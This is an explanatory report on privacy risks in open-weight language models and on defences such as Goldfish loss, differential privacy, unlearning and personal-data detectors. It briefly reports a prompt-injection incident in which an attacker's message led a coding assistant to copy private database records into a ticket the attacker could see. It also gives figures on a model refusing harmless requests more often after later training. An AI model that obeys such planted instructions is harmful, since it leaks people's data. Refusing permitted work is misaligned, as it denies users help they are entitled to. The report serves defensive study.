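The Gemma 3 results cannot replace such a test. Kili Technology notes that the smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and attributes this largely to better training data and methods. If the training data changed that much, the new models may have memorised different data. Gemma 4 also supports more than 140 languages, so a thorough test would need to include prompts in languages other than the original text's.

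Outsiders have little information with which to design their own checks. Google has published a summary of Gemma 4's training data, but an independent evaluation gave the summary a C, mainly because it was too general where the standard template calls for detail.

### Is memorisation the main privacy risk?

Mireshghallah and Li consider leaks from pretraining an overrated threat and argue that how people and companies use models matters more. Findings by Luo and colleagues support the first point for most contact details on the web.

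Many of the risks that concern Mireshghallah and Li arise when a model is running. A model can infer private facts from harmless-looking material. In April 2025, people gave ChatGPT photographs of dimly lit bars and ordinary street corners, and it often identified the place correctly. A model connected to private files can also reveal information to the wrong person. In one incident they describe, an attacker's message caused a coding assistant to read private records from a database and copy them into a support ticket the attacker could see.

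Conversations with hosted models can also leak through poor security that has nothing to do with the model itself. In January 2025, security researchers found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, and conversations people had with those models on their own computers were not in the database. But Mireshghallah and Li acknowledge that running models locally also makes misuse harder to detect. Somebody could use an open-weight model that accepts images, such as Gemma 4, to work out where a person lives from their photographs, and no provider would be able to notice.

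However, there are good reasons to take memorisation seriously. The evidence that Mireshghallah and Li cite is strongest for text that appeared fewer than four times in training, but some people's details appear hundreds or thousands of times. Nazare and colleagues' results also suggest that pretrained models can complete a substantial share of contact details when somebody prompts them with the surrounding text.

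Mireshghallah and Li's research survey is also weaker evidence of misplaced priorities than it may seem. The category with 48.4% of the papers includes work on membership inference, privacy protection during training and the theft of entire models, so the share on models repeating personal data must be smaller. The survey also covers papers from as early as 2016, years before chatbots could search the web, so it was bound to include more work on older problems. The number of papers on a risk also doesn't measure how much harm it causes.

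Inference and memorisation are also hard to separate in practice, because even when a model guesses Ilse's email address, it relies on a pattern in its weights. A deployer can limit some run-time risks by disconnecting the model from the web or a customer database, but the model could still produce her address.

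## What can developers do before they release the weights?

A developer cannot repair copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so any protection meant to cover every copy must be in the weights before release. It must also withstand fine-tuning by other people and extraction methods that researchers may not invent for years.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swiss national model of the same name, which has public training data. Its developers assumed that users could undo any safety training, so they filtered the text before training began.

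### Removing personal data from the training text

The Apertus developers used pattern-matching rules to find email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each one with a marker that gives only its type. The rules take little enough computation to run on hundreds of terabytes of text. If they remove every email address at a company, the model cannot learn the company's address format and use it to guess an employee's address, as it might if only that employee's details were deleted on request.

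But such rules find personal data only when it has a predictable form. They would probably miss an address written as "ivarnholt at fenmark dot example" because it has no @ sign. The Apertus rules did not cover names, home addresses or telephone numbers. The developers also left mathematical text and computer code unfiltered, because the rules produced too many false matches there. Source code often includes programmers' names and email addresses, so some contact details probably remain.

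The developers also removed text from websites whose owners object to AI training. Owners can state this objection in robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages they may copy. Hernández-Cano and colleagues checked the files of the largest English and non-English sites, up to a million of each, as of January 2025. They then deleted blocked text from web snapshots going back to 2013, removing about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. This removes names and life stories that no pattern would catch. However, the site of a small firm like Ilse's may not be among the largest, and if a site has closed and its file is gone, its old text stays in.

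### Removing repeated text

Models memorise repeated text far more readily, so developers can reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates from the training data. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a short fingerprint of each page and keeping one page per fingerprint. Near copies are harder to find. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (Hans, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a news article that many sites publish with different headers, advertisements and footers. A matching rule loose enough to catch these copies also deletes pages that are merely similar.

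Deduplication, like diluting sensitive text or placing it early in training, makes memorisation less likely but does not rule it out. Even perfect deduplication would leave the journalist Rob Price's telephone number in about 300 articles, because the articles are not copies of one another.

### Goldfish loss

Ordinary training scores the model's prediction of every token. Hans and colleagues proposed leaving some tokens out of the scoring, a method they call Goldfish loss. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce:

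loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still processes the omitted tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them.

The software has to omit the same tokens each time a passage appears. Otherwise, the model would eventually learn all of them from different copies. Hans and colleagues therefore use a hash function, which turns an input into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. They apply it to the h tokens before each position to get a number between 0 and 1, and omit the token at that position if the number is below 1/k.

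This example uses h = 3, k = 4 and made-up hash values, with each word as one token:

| Previous three words | Next word | Hash value | Does the next word count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilse began surveying | the | 0.71 | Yes |
| began surveying the | old | 0.46 | Yes |
| surveying the old | harbour | 0.13 | No |
| the old harbour | wall | 0.88 | Yes |

Every copy of this sentence produces the same hash values, so "harbour" never counts. If someone later prompts the model with the start of the sentence, the model has to guess the word after "the old". If it guesses "town", the text no longer matches the original, and the model is less likely to produce the memorised continuation.

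Leaving some tokens out of the training loss reduces verbatim copying more for long passages than for short ones. Suppose a model gives every token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.999. Hans and colleagues calculate that it would reproduce 256 tokens in full 77% of the time. If a third of the tokens are left out of the loss, and the model guesses each of those correctly with a probability of 0.95, the figure falls to about 1%. For a 16-token passage, it falls only from 98% to 75%.

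In a test designed to cause memorisation, Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B 100 times on the same 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 articles with ordinary training and none with Goldfish loss (k = 4). They also trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. With k = 4, about 81% of the models' first departures from the original text came at an omitted token, which is good evidence that the omissions caused them. *Democratizing AI* (2025) used k = 2 on models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters and also found that memorisation fell to about the level of unseen text. Memorisation rose slightly as the larger model trained, probably because that model had already memorised some of the omitted tokens in earlier training.

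This method requires more training text. With k = 4, a model needs 26.7 billion tokens to get as many scored tokens as an ordinary model gets from 20 billion.

### How well Goldfish loss worked in Apertus

The Apertus developers chose a much lighter setting, k = 50 and h = 50, which omitted about 2% of 15 trillion tokens. To test it, they planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times. They gave the trained models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens the models generated with the original. Their main score, Rouge-L, is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the original. Under greedy decoding, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.188 on passages with 128 copies and 0.178 on passages with none.

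That result alone is weak evidence for Goldfish loss, because 128 copies are very few among 15 trillion tokens. The Hubble results suggest that clear memorisation in a corpus of that size could take about 2,400 copies, so a model trained without it might also have scored low.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with and without Goldfish loss. After training on 128 copies of each passage, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the Goldfish models stayed below 0.4. The Goldfish models did about as well as the ordinary ones on general benchmarks, even though training had omitted 2% of the tokens.

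Apertus did memorise some text. Of 10,672 planted passages, 22 scored at least 0.7, and all came from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies on the web break lines in different places, and a change to any of the preceding 50 tokens changes the hash value. A token that did not count in one copy therefore counted in another, and the model could learn the whole passage.

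This weakness matters for personal data. Ilse's email address follows different text on her staff page and in a conference programme, so the hash function would select different tokens each time. Even if every page were identical, a five-token address would have no tokens omitted about 90% of the time at Apertus's 2% rate. Apertus therefore protects her address mainly through its email filter.

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, kept the same personal-data filter and Goldfish loss. It claims that Goldfish loss "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens. This is too strong, because omitting one token in 50 on average leaves about 36% of 50-token stretches with no omission, and a model can often guess a missing token from context.

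A determined attacker can also recover more text than the Apertus tests did. Those tests used greedy decoding and one form of sampling. Hans and colleagues found that beam search recovered more text as k increased, and Apertus's k is far higher than the 3 or 4 that worked best for them. Membership inference also still worked on their models. One test identified more than 60% of the training passages at every setting they tried, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

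### Differential privacy

The formal definition of differential privacy compares the results of training with and without one record. Training involves random choices, so the same text can produce many different models. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

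P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much the record can change the probability of any result, and delta (δ) is a small extra allowance. Lower values mean more privacy. If both were zero, the model could learn nothing from the record. As a rough guide, Dreben writes in a personal essay that people usually consider an ε of 1 or less strong, and that critics called the 2020 US census's value of about 19.6 too weak.

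Developers usually achieve this limit by changing each training step:

1. Compute separately how each example in a batch would adjust the weights.
2. Shrink any adjustment that exceeds a fixed size. This is called clipping, and it stops one unusual record from having a large effect.
3. Add the adjustments together, then add random noise in proportion to the clipping limit, which obscures each record's remaining effect.
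4. Divide by the batch size and update the weights.

The noise also obscures part of what the examples have in common. Larger batches help, because common patterns add up across examples while the noise stays the same. Choosing the examples at random also helps, because nobody can be sure which steps used a particular record.

### VaultGemma's guarantee and its cost

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025), its technical report, gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one.

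Under the guarantee, no membership test can correctly flag training sequences at more than about 7.4 (e²) times the rate at which it wrongly flags absent ones. A test that wrongly flags 0.1% of absent sequences can correctly flag at most about 0.74% of those used in training. The limit also holds for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which is especially valuable for weights that Google cannot recall.

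Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation in the same way as Gemma 3, using about a million training samples, and found no exact or near copies. All the earlier and later Gemma models in the comparison had memorised some text. However, *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, argues that this test probably misses the sequences most likely to be memorised. That is plausible, because a random sample may contain few of the most repeated passages. Google also filtered out some personal information before training, so differential privacy may not be the only reason the test found no copies.

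The loss of capability was large:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 has a newer design and training method than VaultGemma, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between them.

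Training also took a lot of computation. Each batch contained about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, more than 100 times the smaller Apertus model's starting batch size. Google ran 100,000 training steps of this size on 2,048 chips. *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), adds that the noise makes training less stable.

### Why repeated facts have less protection

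VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time. If two sequences contain the same text, Google counts them as separate units, and its sampling could include a single document up to seven times. Under the standard rule for groups of records, ε is multiplied by the number of sequences that contain the text. The last column shows the most that any test could detect with a false-positive rate of 0.1%:

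| Sequences containing the detail | ε | Highest possible detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | Almost 100% |

With four sequences, the guarantee no longer gives a useful limit at this false-positive rate. The real risk may still be low, because these are worst-case figures and noise still weakens memorisation. But Google could not give Rob Price the same guarantee as someone whose number appeared once.

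Hans and colleagues see this as an advantage of Goldfish loss, which can stop a model from copying long passages of a document even when the document appears many times. The two methods therefore have different strengths, but neither offers much assurance about a short detail that appears in many different documents.

### Unlearning

All these methods work before or during the main training. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular material from a finished model, so that the model behaves as if it had never processed it. A developer could use it shortly before release, after finding that the model has memorised a patient's record. Retraining from scratch without the record would be more reliable, but it costs far too much for most large models.

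Developers commonly train the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while using other training examples to help it keep its general abilities. Tests then often show that the model no longer gives the old answer. But the information may still be in the weights, and further training can bring the answer back.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested several unlearning methods on two open-weight models. In one set of experiments, a method reduced accuracy on the removed material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. Brief retraining on that material restored accuracy to about 77%. This is a worst case, because anyone who retrains a model on the removed material must already have it. Retraining on other text, including unrelated text, also restored performance, but more slowly.

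Xu and colleagues classify the results by whether the loss is permanent and whether it damages other abilities. Most methods either suppressed the material temporarily or damaged the model as a whole. The researchers found only one case in which the loss looked both permanent and limited to its target. The damage also tended to build up over many removals in a row, which is a problem for a developer that receives a steady stream of removal requests.

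Yoon, Hong and colleagues (*Rethinking Benign Relearning*, 2026) trained a model on facts about 200 invented authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and then fine-tuned it on harmless questions about other authors. Some of the removed names came back, although the fine-tuning text did not mention them. A deployer could therefore restore removed data by accident while adapting a model to an ordinary task. The researchers also found that rewording the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning made the names much less likely to return and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

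Unlearning may still reduce accidental leaks from copies that nobody fine-tunes. But for an open-weight model, it is a poor substitute for leaving the data out, because the developer cannot control later training.

### Are formal guarantees worth the cost?

Damien Desfontaines argues in *Five things privacy experts know about AI* that removing identifiers, deduplicating text and adding filters are ad hoc protections that do not solve the problem, and that at best they reduce accidents in normal use and make attacks slightly harder until someone finds a way round them. Desfontaines considers differential privacy the only robust way to prevent memorisation.

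The argument is stronger for open weights than for hosted models, because an attacker can try any new method on downloaded weights indefinitely. The 22 passages that Apertus memorised also fit it, because ordinary formatting differences were enough to defeat Goldfish loss.

But differential privacy requires a developer to define what to protect. To protect Ilse as a person, the developer would have to know every document that mentions her, including those that identify her only by her job title. Desfontaines considers this "fundamentally impossible" for text collected from the open web. VaultGemma's training avoids this problem by protecting sequences of text rather than people, which is a weaker guarantee.

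Desfontaines therefore recommends differential privacy mainly for fine-tuning on well-understood data or for training a smaller model entirely on such data. This suits a hospital, which can identify all of a patient's records and treat them as one unit. In the experiments by Noor and colleagues, fine-tuning with differential privacy prevented extraction of the planted contact details.

Ad hoc methods are still worth using for general models trained on web text. Many leaks happen when someone asks an ordinary question and receives a private person's phone number, with no attacker involved. An email filter that removes 95% of addresses would prevent many such leaks with little effort, even if a skilled attacker could recover some of the rest. Because some addresses would remain, it would be wrong to describe the resulting model as free of personal data.

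### Effects on hallucination

None of these methods is designed to reduce hallucination, and most could make it worse. If Goldfish loss omits two digits of Ilse's telephone number, the model may remember the others and guess those two, which could produce a stranger's number. If a birthday appears on fifty identical pages, deduplication can leave only one, and a model is then less likely to remember the date. VaultGemma's low TriviaQA score shows how much factual knowledge a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy, and a model that knows less will give more wrong answers unless it also declines to answer more often.

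Removing personal data may prevent some invented facts but lead to others. A model trained on text in which markers replace personal data may output a marker where it would otherwise have invented an email address. But unlearning an answer does not by itself teach a model to decline, so it may invent a new one.

Developers can address invented facts more directly by rewarding the model during training for abstaining when it does not know the answer, as in the *KARL* experiments. Every downloaded copy starts with that training, although later fine-tuning may weaken its effect, as it can weaken refusals.

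## What can those who run an open model do?

A deployer controls the model's instructions, the documents it can draw on, and the checks on its answers. These measures don't change what the model has memorised, but they can keep many invented and leaked facts from reaching anyone.

### Choosing and testing a model

Accuracy scores alone hide guessing, so a deployer should look for tests that count wrong answers and abstentions separately. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, give both for the old and new versions of the Swiss national model. All figures are percentages:

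| Result | 8B, version 1.0 | 8B, version 1.5 | 70B, version 1.0 | 70B, version 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short factual questions answered wrongly | 71.9 | 71.5 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| Short factual questions answered correctly | 18.8 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 23.3 |
| Short factual questions declined | 9.4 | 13.3 | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| Questions about fabricated things declined | 27.0 | 87.1 | 61.5 | 87.9 |
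| Questions about "mixed" things declined | 18.5 | 38.2 | 15.7 | 29.0 |

The new models are far better at declining questions about nonexistent things. They still answer more than 80% of questions about real things, and most of those answers are wrong. It is unclear which row best predicts answers about a private person like Ilse Varnholt. If she is absent from the training text, the model has no more information about her than about a fabricated person. But her name consists of familiar parts, and the models were much more likely to answer the "mixed" questions, which apparently recombine parts of real names.

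Xu and colleagues also asked the release candidates about private people in five languages, including questions that assumed a nonexistent lawsuit. The models nearly always rejected that false premise, except in Serbian. The report gives no counts, but the exception is a good reason to test a model in every language its users speak.

Deployers can write a similar test themselves by asking about made-up customers or colleagues, so that any specific answer is wrong. It would be encouraging if the model invented nothing in 300 such questions, but a model that invents facts 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing. At 10,000 questions a month, that model would invent facts about 100 times.

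The test should use the exact files and settings that will be deployed. A month before the release of Apertus 1.5, engineers from 15 organisations tested the weights. One company, OnPrem.ai, found that a faulty setting in the 70-billion-parameter model let it keep generating text after requesting an outside tool and invent the tool's result. A user would have received an invented search result that looked like evidence. The developers corrected the setting before release.

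### Limiting questions about named people

Many applications do not need to discuss individuals. A shop's chatbot can decline any question that contains a person's name, unless the name is on a short list of staff who deal with the public. Code that checks for names before the question reaches the model is more reliable than a written instruction, because a user may persuade the model to ignore the instruction. Like a provider's list of blocked names, the code will miss indirect descriptions, and it will sometimes mistake the name of a street or brand for a person's.

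When the work involves people, a deployer can replace names with codes such as "Client 17" before the text reaches the model, then restore the names afterwards. The model can then summarise a complaint without seeing a name that might prompt it to output a memorised address. Some tools insert realistic fake details instead, which keeps the text natural, but small models asked to make up these details tend to repeat examples from their instructions. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) aims to reduce this repetition.

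### Answering from sources

A deployer can use retrieval, in which a search program picks relevant passages from a collection and adds them to the prompt. The deployer instructs the model to answer only from those passages, so it no longer has to rely on its weights for facts. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to use a web browser and published basic code for connecting one. On a set of expert-level questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 10.9% without tools and 17.3% with them, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 14.9% without tools. These scores don't show how many invented facts retrieval prevents, because they count correct answers and the tools may have included a program for running code.

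Giving a model a few selected passages works better than giving it a whole archive. Xu and colleagues tested how well their models find and combine facts in long inputs. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 91.7% on inputs of about 8,000 tokens, 65.9% at 128,000 and 45.6% at 256,000.

A deployer can also require a quotation with each claim and have an ordinary program check that the quoted words appear in the source. This check takes little computation and catches invented quotations, but it misses accurate quotations that are about a different person named Ilse Varnholt or come from a source that is wrong. Retrieval also brings in whatever personal data the collection contains, so the search must return only documents that the user is allowed to read.

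### Allowing the model to abstain

The deployer can state in the instructions that "not found" is an acceptable answer when the search finds nothing, and design the application so that a blank field does not count as an error. If a form requires a date of birth, the model may invent one. The deployer can also ask the model each question twice and withhold answers that disagree, as in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. This doubles the computation but does not require access to the weights.

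Open weights also allow operators to use a hallucination probe, a small program that checks the numbers a model computes internally for signs of invention. Xu and colleagues report that such probes at first failed on the 8-billion-parameter Apertus because those numbers grow about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After corrections, a probe reached an AUC of 0.90, meaning it scores a random hallucinated example higher than a random sound one 90% of the time.

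That result would be less useful in practice than it sounds. If the probe's scores for correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct answers will catch about 70% of wrong ones. On 1,000 of the short factual questions, Apertus 1.5 8B would give roughly 715 wrong answers and 152 correct ones. A probe that did equally well on them would remove about 502 of the wrong answers and 15 of the correct ones. Users would still receive about 213 wrong answers and 137 correct ones, so the deployer would do better to supply a source or choose another model.

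A model can also abstain too often. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the same model refused 3.6% after its first round of instruction training and 81.5% in its final version. Xu and colleagues caution that refusing some of these requests is legitimate, so only the trend is meaningful. A deployer whose users keep getting refusals may well switch to a less careful model.

### Detecting personal data in outputs

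A personal-data detector marks names, addresses, account numbers and similar details in a text. The deployer's program then masks them or blocks the whole answer. Microsoft's detector, Presidio, combines pattern-matching rules with software that recognises names. Newer detectors are small language models. The best known are OpenAI's Privacy Filter, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the GLiNER family.

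The table gives each detector's recall (the share of personal details it finds) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct). The first three rows come from *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces the detector of that name. The last row comes from the study of fake replacements, which tested Privacy Filter on the 100 synthetic samples that OpenAI supplies with it.

| Detector | Text | Recall | Precision |
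| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLiNER2-PII | Legal and medical | 68% to 72% | Below 52% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Legal and medical | 64% to 67% | 25% to 27% |
| gliner_multi_pii-v1 | Legal and medical | 31% | 48% to 52% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Synthetic samples | 63% | 62% |

*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested Privacy Filter on 32 sets of text and found that it beat Presidio on every set labelled for personal data, by 0.12 to 0.42 in F1. On the synthetic samples, dates caused 44.5% of its false alarms, and non-English addresses were its most common type of miss. It failed on non-Latin scripts, so deployers should not rely on it for languages such as Greek or Korean.

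Some of the errors reflect disagreement about which details to label. In the *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), OpenAI discusses SPY, a synthetic collection of legal questions and medical consultations that labels only details about the person asking. A detector that marks anyone else's name in SPY scores lower on precision, even though a deployer would probably want that name marked. The legal and medical texts in the table are probably SPY, in which case the 25% is too harsh. OpenAI suggests that deployers set their own definitions and tune the detector to their own text.

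### A detector at work on a million outputs

Suppose a deployer's model produces a million outputs, and 0.1% of them contain personal data. The deployer runs a detector that blocks 95% of the outputs with personal data and 1% of the harmless ones. It blocks 950 of the 1,000 outputs with personal data and misses 50, but it also blocks 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only 8.7% of the blocked outputs contain personal data, and a person who spent 30 seconds on each blocked output would need 91 hours to sort them.

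The result depends heavily on how common personal data is:

| Outputs with personal data | Caught | Missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Share of blocked outputs with personal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 83.3% |
| 50% | 475,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 99.0% |

A public chatbot is near the top of this table, where false alarms are the main nuisance, while a system that writes letters to patients is near the bottom, where misses matter more. For the same reason, precision measured on medical text is a poor guide to how a detector would perform on ordinary chat.

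*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors in a way that is more useful for chatbots. It sets each detector's threshold so that it raises false alarms on 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and then compares recall. The study's own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons, judged by the study's own labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the deployer in the example would block 999 harmless outputs instead of 9,990. But recall usually falls when the threshold rises, and the example's 95% recall is well above the figures in the table of detectors. At 65% recall, the deployer would miss 350 of the 1,000.

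Masking a few words is milder than blocking an answer, since a wrongly masked date in a history lesson does little harm. But masking leaves any personal data that the detector misses visible in the text. The operators of the French government's chatbot comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), are stricter with the conversations they publish. A language model screens each conversation, and they drop the whole conversation if it seems to contain personal data, which removes about 5% of them. People can use a public form to report conversations that the screening missed.

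### Why a detector cannot check the truth

A personal-data detector recognises names and dates by their form and context, so it will flag both "Ilse Varnholt was born on 4 May" and "Ilse Varnholt was born on 9 June", or neither. It cannot determine which date is right, because that depends on a birth record that is not in the text. It also flags invented telephone numbers just as it flags real ones. Masking the number is sensible in both cases, because it may belong to somebody.

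False accusations are harder to mask. In "Ilse Varnholt has a conviction for fraud", the detector may mask the name but would leave the conviction, which is not an identifier. If the rest of the answer mentions her firm and job title, readers will still know who is being accused.

A separate safety classifier can help because it sorts whole answers by subject. Xu and colleagues used one such open model, Llama Guard 3, to judge toxic text. They organised their own checks around a list of hazards from the industry group MLCommons, which has categories for privacy and defamation. A classifier can learn to flag any answer that accuses a named person of a crime, but it would also flag an accurate summary of a court judgment, so somebody has to compare the answer with a source.

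A more flexible option is to have a second language model edit each answer. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested this on assistants that can combine facts from several conversations into something private. The editing model could leave an answer unchanged, delete exact passages, or replace it with a refusal if nothing useful remained. Full disclosures fell by about 99%, but refusals on ordinary tasks rose. The editor also had an explicit description of what it could disclose, which a deployer would have to write for each type of user. The editor was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, so a clinic that copied the method would have to send its text to an outside company or find an open model that edits equally well.

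### Apertus's deletion filter

The developers of Apertus planned a filter that would let every deployer apply people's deletion requests. In the use policy for version 1.0, quoted in *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, they promise to regularly provide a file of hash values that reflects the requests they have received. They "strongly" advise deployers to download the file every six months and apply it to the model's outputs. The policy also makes deployers responsible under data protection law for the personal data they process.

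The policy does not explain what the developers would hash, but a scheme of this kind would probably work as follows:

1. Ilse asks the developers to delete her telephone number.
2. They put it in a standard format, compute its hash, and add the hash to the file. The number itself is not in the file.
3. A deployer's program finds strings in each output that could be telephone numbers, puts them in the same format and hashes them.
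4. If a hash matches one in the file, the program removes that string.

California uses a similar design for data brokers, companies that trade in personal details. According to CalPrivacy's *Working with the data*, the state standardises and hashes the identifiers that people submit with deletion requests, and brokers compare the hashes with their own records. Their task is easier because their records already keep telephone numbers and email addresses in separate fields.

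The output filter file for Apertus had apparently not appeared by late July 2026, ten months after version 1.0. Swiss AI's download page for the larger model, *Apertus 70B 2509*, still stated "Currently no output filter is provided" and advised users to check back regularly.

The file would have had serious weaknesses if it had appeared. A small change to the input produces a completely different hash, so this filter, like the one on Apertus's training text, would miss an email address written out in words. Standard formats handle differences in capitals and spaces, but no format covers every way of writing "Ilse lives above the bakery on Quay Street". The near-verbatim matching used to measure memorisation would not work either, because similar texts do not have similar hashes.

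The file could also leak the details it was meant to protect. There are only 10 billion ten-digit telephone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion hashes a second could recover every number in the file within ten seconds. The file would then serve as a list of people who had asked for privacy. Adding a secret key before hashing would prevent this, but every deployer would need the key, so anyone could get it.

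A deliberately slow hash function is a partial remedy. If each hash takes a tenth of a second, one processor needs about 32 years to try every number, though a thousand processors need only 12 days. The delay also slows the deployer's own checks. Hashing a few possible telephone numbers in an answer would take under a second, but checking every run of one to ten words in a 500-word answer takes 4,955 hashes, or more than eight minutes.

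Deployers do not have to apply the file. The policy only advises them to, and a contributor to the forum argued that the policy does not bind people who receive a copy from someone else under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### New weights instead of a filter

Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* also states that there is no output filter, but the developers no longer promise one. They now aim to handle deletion requests by updating the filters on their training data and releasing new weights at least twice a year. They strongly advise deployers to install the new weights every six months.

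This avoids publishing hashes and could handle reworded text, which a list of hashes cannot. But it is slow. If Ilse's request just misses one release, she waits six months for the next, and a deployer who updates on a different half-yearly cycle may run the old weights for almost six months more. Installing an update also takes work. The 70-billion-parameter model is about 132 gigabytes, and a deployer who has fine-tuned the old version must repeat the fine-tuning and the tests.

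Switching to new weights may not remove Ilse's number either. The developers built Apertus 1.5 by further training the version 1.0 models, so it started with whatever those models had memorised. Leaving her number out of the new text stops the model from learning it again, and the Hubble experiment suggests that later training weakens what was memorised. Only testing the new weights, or training from scratch without the number, would settle whether it is gone.

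Version 1.5 makes deployers easier to reach. Anyone who downloads it from the official page must accept the use policy and share an email address, which Xu and colleagues say lets the developers send updates. People who get the weights elsewhere will not receive these updates.

### What a hospital, a small firm and a hobbyist can maintain

| Task | Hospital | Small firm | Hobbyist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
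| Testing | Own questions in each language, after every update | A few hundred questions per version | A few questions with known answers |
| Named people | Only patients in the user's care | Excluded where possible | No questions about private people |
| Sources | Patient records, with access rights | The firm's own documents | Web search or a pasted document |
| Detector | Tuned to its own notes | Presidio with simple masking | Of little use |
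| New weights | Scheduled, with a trial period | Twice a year | Occasionally |

A hospital cannot block all personal data, because a discharge summary needs the patient's details. It should instead run its personal-data detector on text that leaves the hospital, such as a research data set, and staff should check what the detector passes. The hospital can afford to fine-tune the detector. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* found that fine-tuning began to help at about 1,000 labelled examples for medical text, against 100 to 500 for other text, although all of these examples were synthetic. The hospital can also afford powerful hardware. Compression can shrink Apertus 1.5 70B to 49 gibibytes, which fits on a single 96-gigabyte graphics processor. The main protection against invented facts is a doctor who compares each summary with the record before signing it, and the hospital has to allow time for that.

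A small firm should spend most of its effort on narrowing the task. An assistant that answers only from the firm's product manuals would rarely need to mention Ilse. Presidio runs on an ordinary processor, whereas *OpenAI Privacy Filter* lists a graphics processor as a requirement for OpenAI's detector. With 10,000 answers a month and the rates in the earlier example, the detector would flag about 110 answers, including false alarms, and one employee could check them in an hour. A firm that cannot spare the hour can pay a company to host the model with filters, but it would lose some of the privacy of running the model locally.

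When a hobbyist runs a model on a laptop, a detector would mask personal details only after the model had produced them, and only from the hobbyist. Few hobbyists will maintain a deletion list or test new weights twice a year, but they can keep the server off the open internet and look up any claim about a real person before repeating it. Someone who runs a model to find Ilse's address will do neither, and no measure in this section protects her from that person.

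## Who is responsible in law, and can a person have data corrected or erased?

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to correct false personal data about them and, in some cases, to erase data. The request goes to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. European authorities agree that these rights cover what a model outputs about a person, but disagree about whether they cover the model's weights. If they do, someone like Ilse Varnholt can ask a developer for correction or erasure before any user has asked the model about her.

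### Are weights personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority, argues that language models do not store personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights capture only how these fragments relate to one another. The EU's Court of Justice has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data, but unlike tokens, those strings identify a particular device or car, and through it a person.

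The Hamburg authority also points out that the Court counts a means of identification only if it is lawful and does not take disproportionate effort. Extracting training text takes expertise, money and a copy of the text to check against, and some attacks may be illegal in Germany.

The argument about tokens is weak, because the characters in a text file also identify nobody on their own. Llama 3.1 70B generated almost an entire novel from tokens. The argument about effort is weaker for open weights than for hosted chatbots, since anyone can test downloaded weights without getting past a company's defences. Strangers also received the journalist Rob Price's number without attacking anything. But the authority is right that a plausible detail in an output does not prove memorisation, and the tests with matched controls confirm this.

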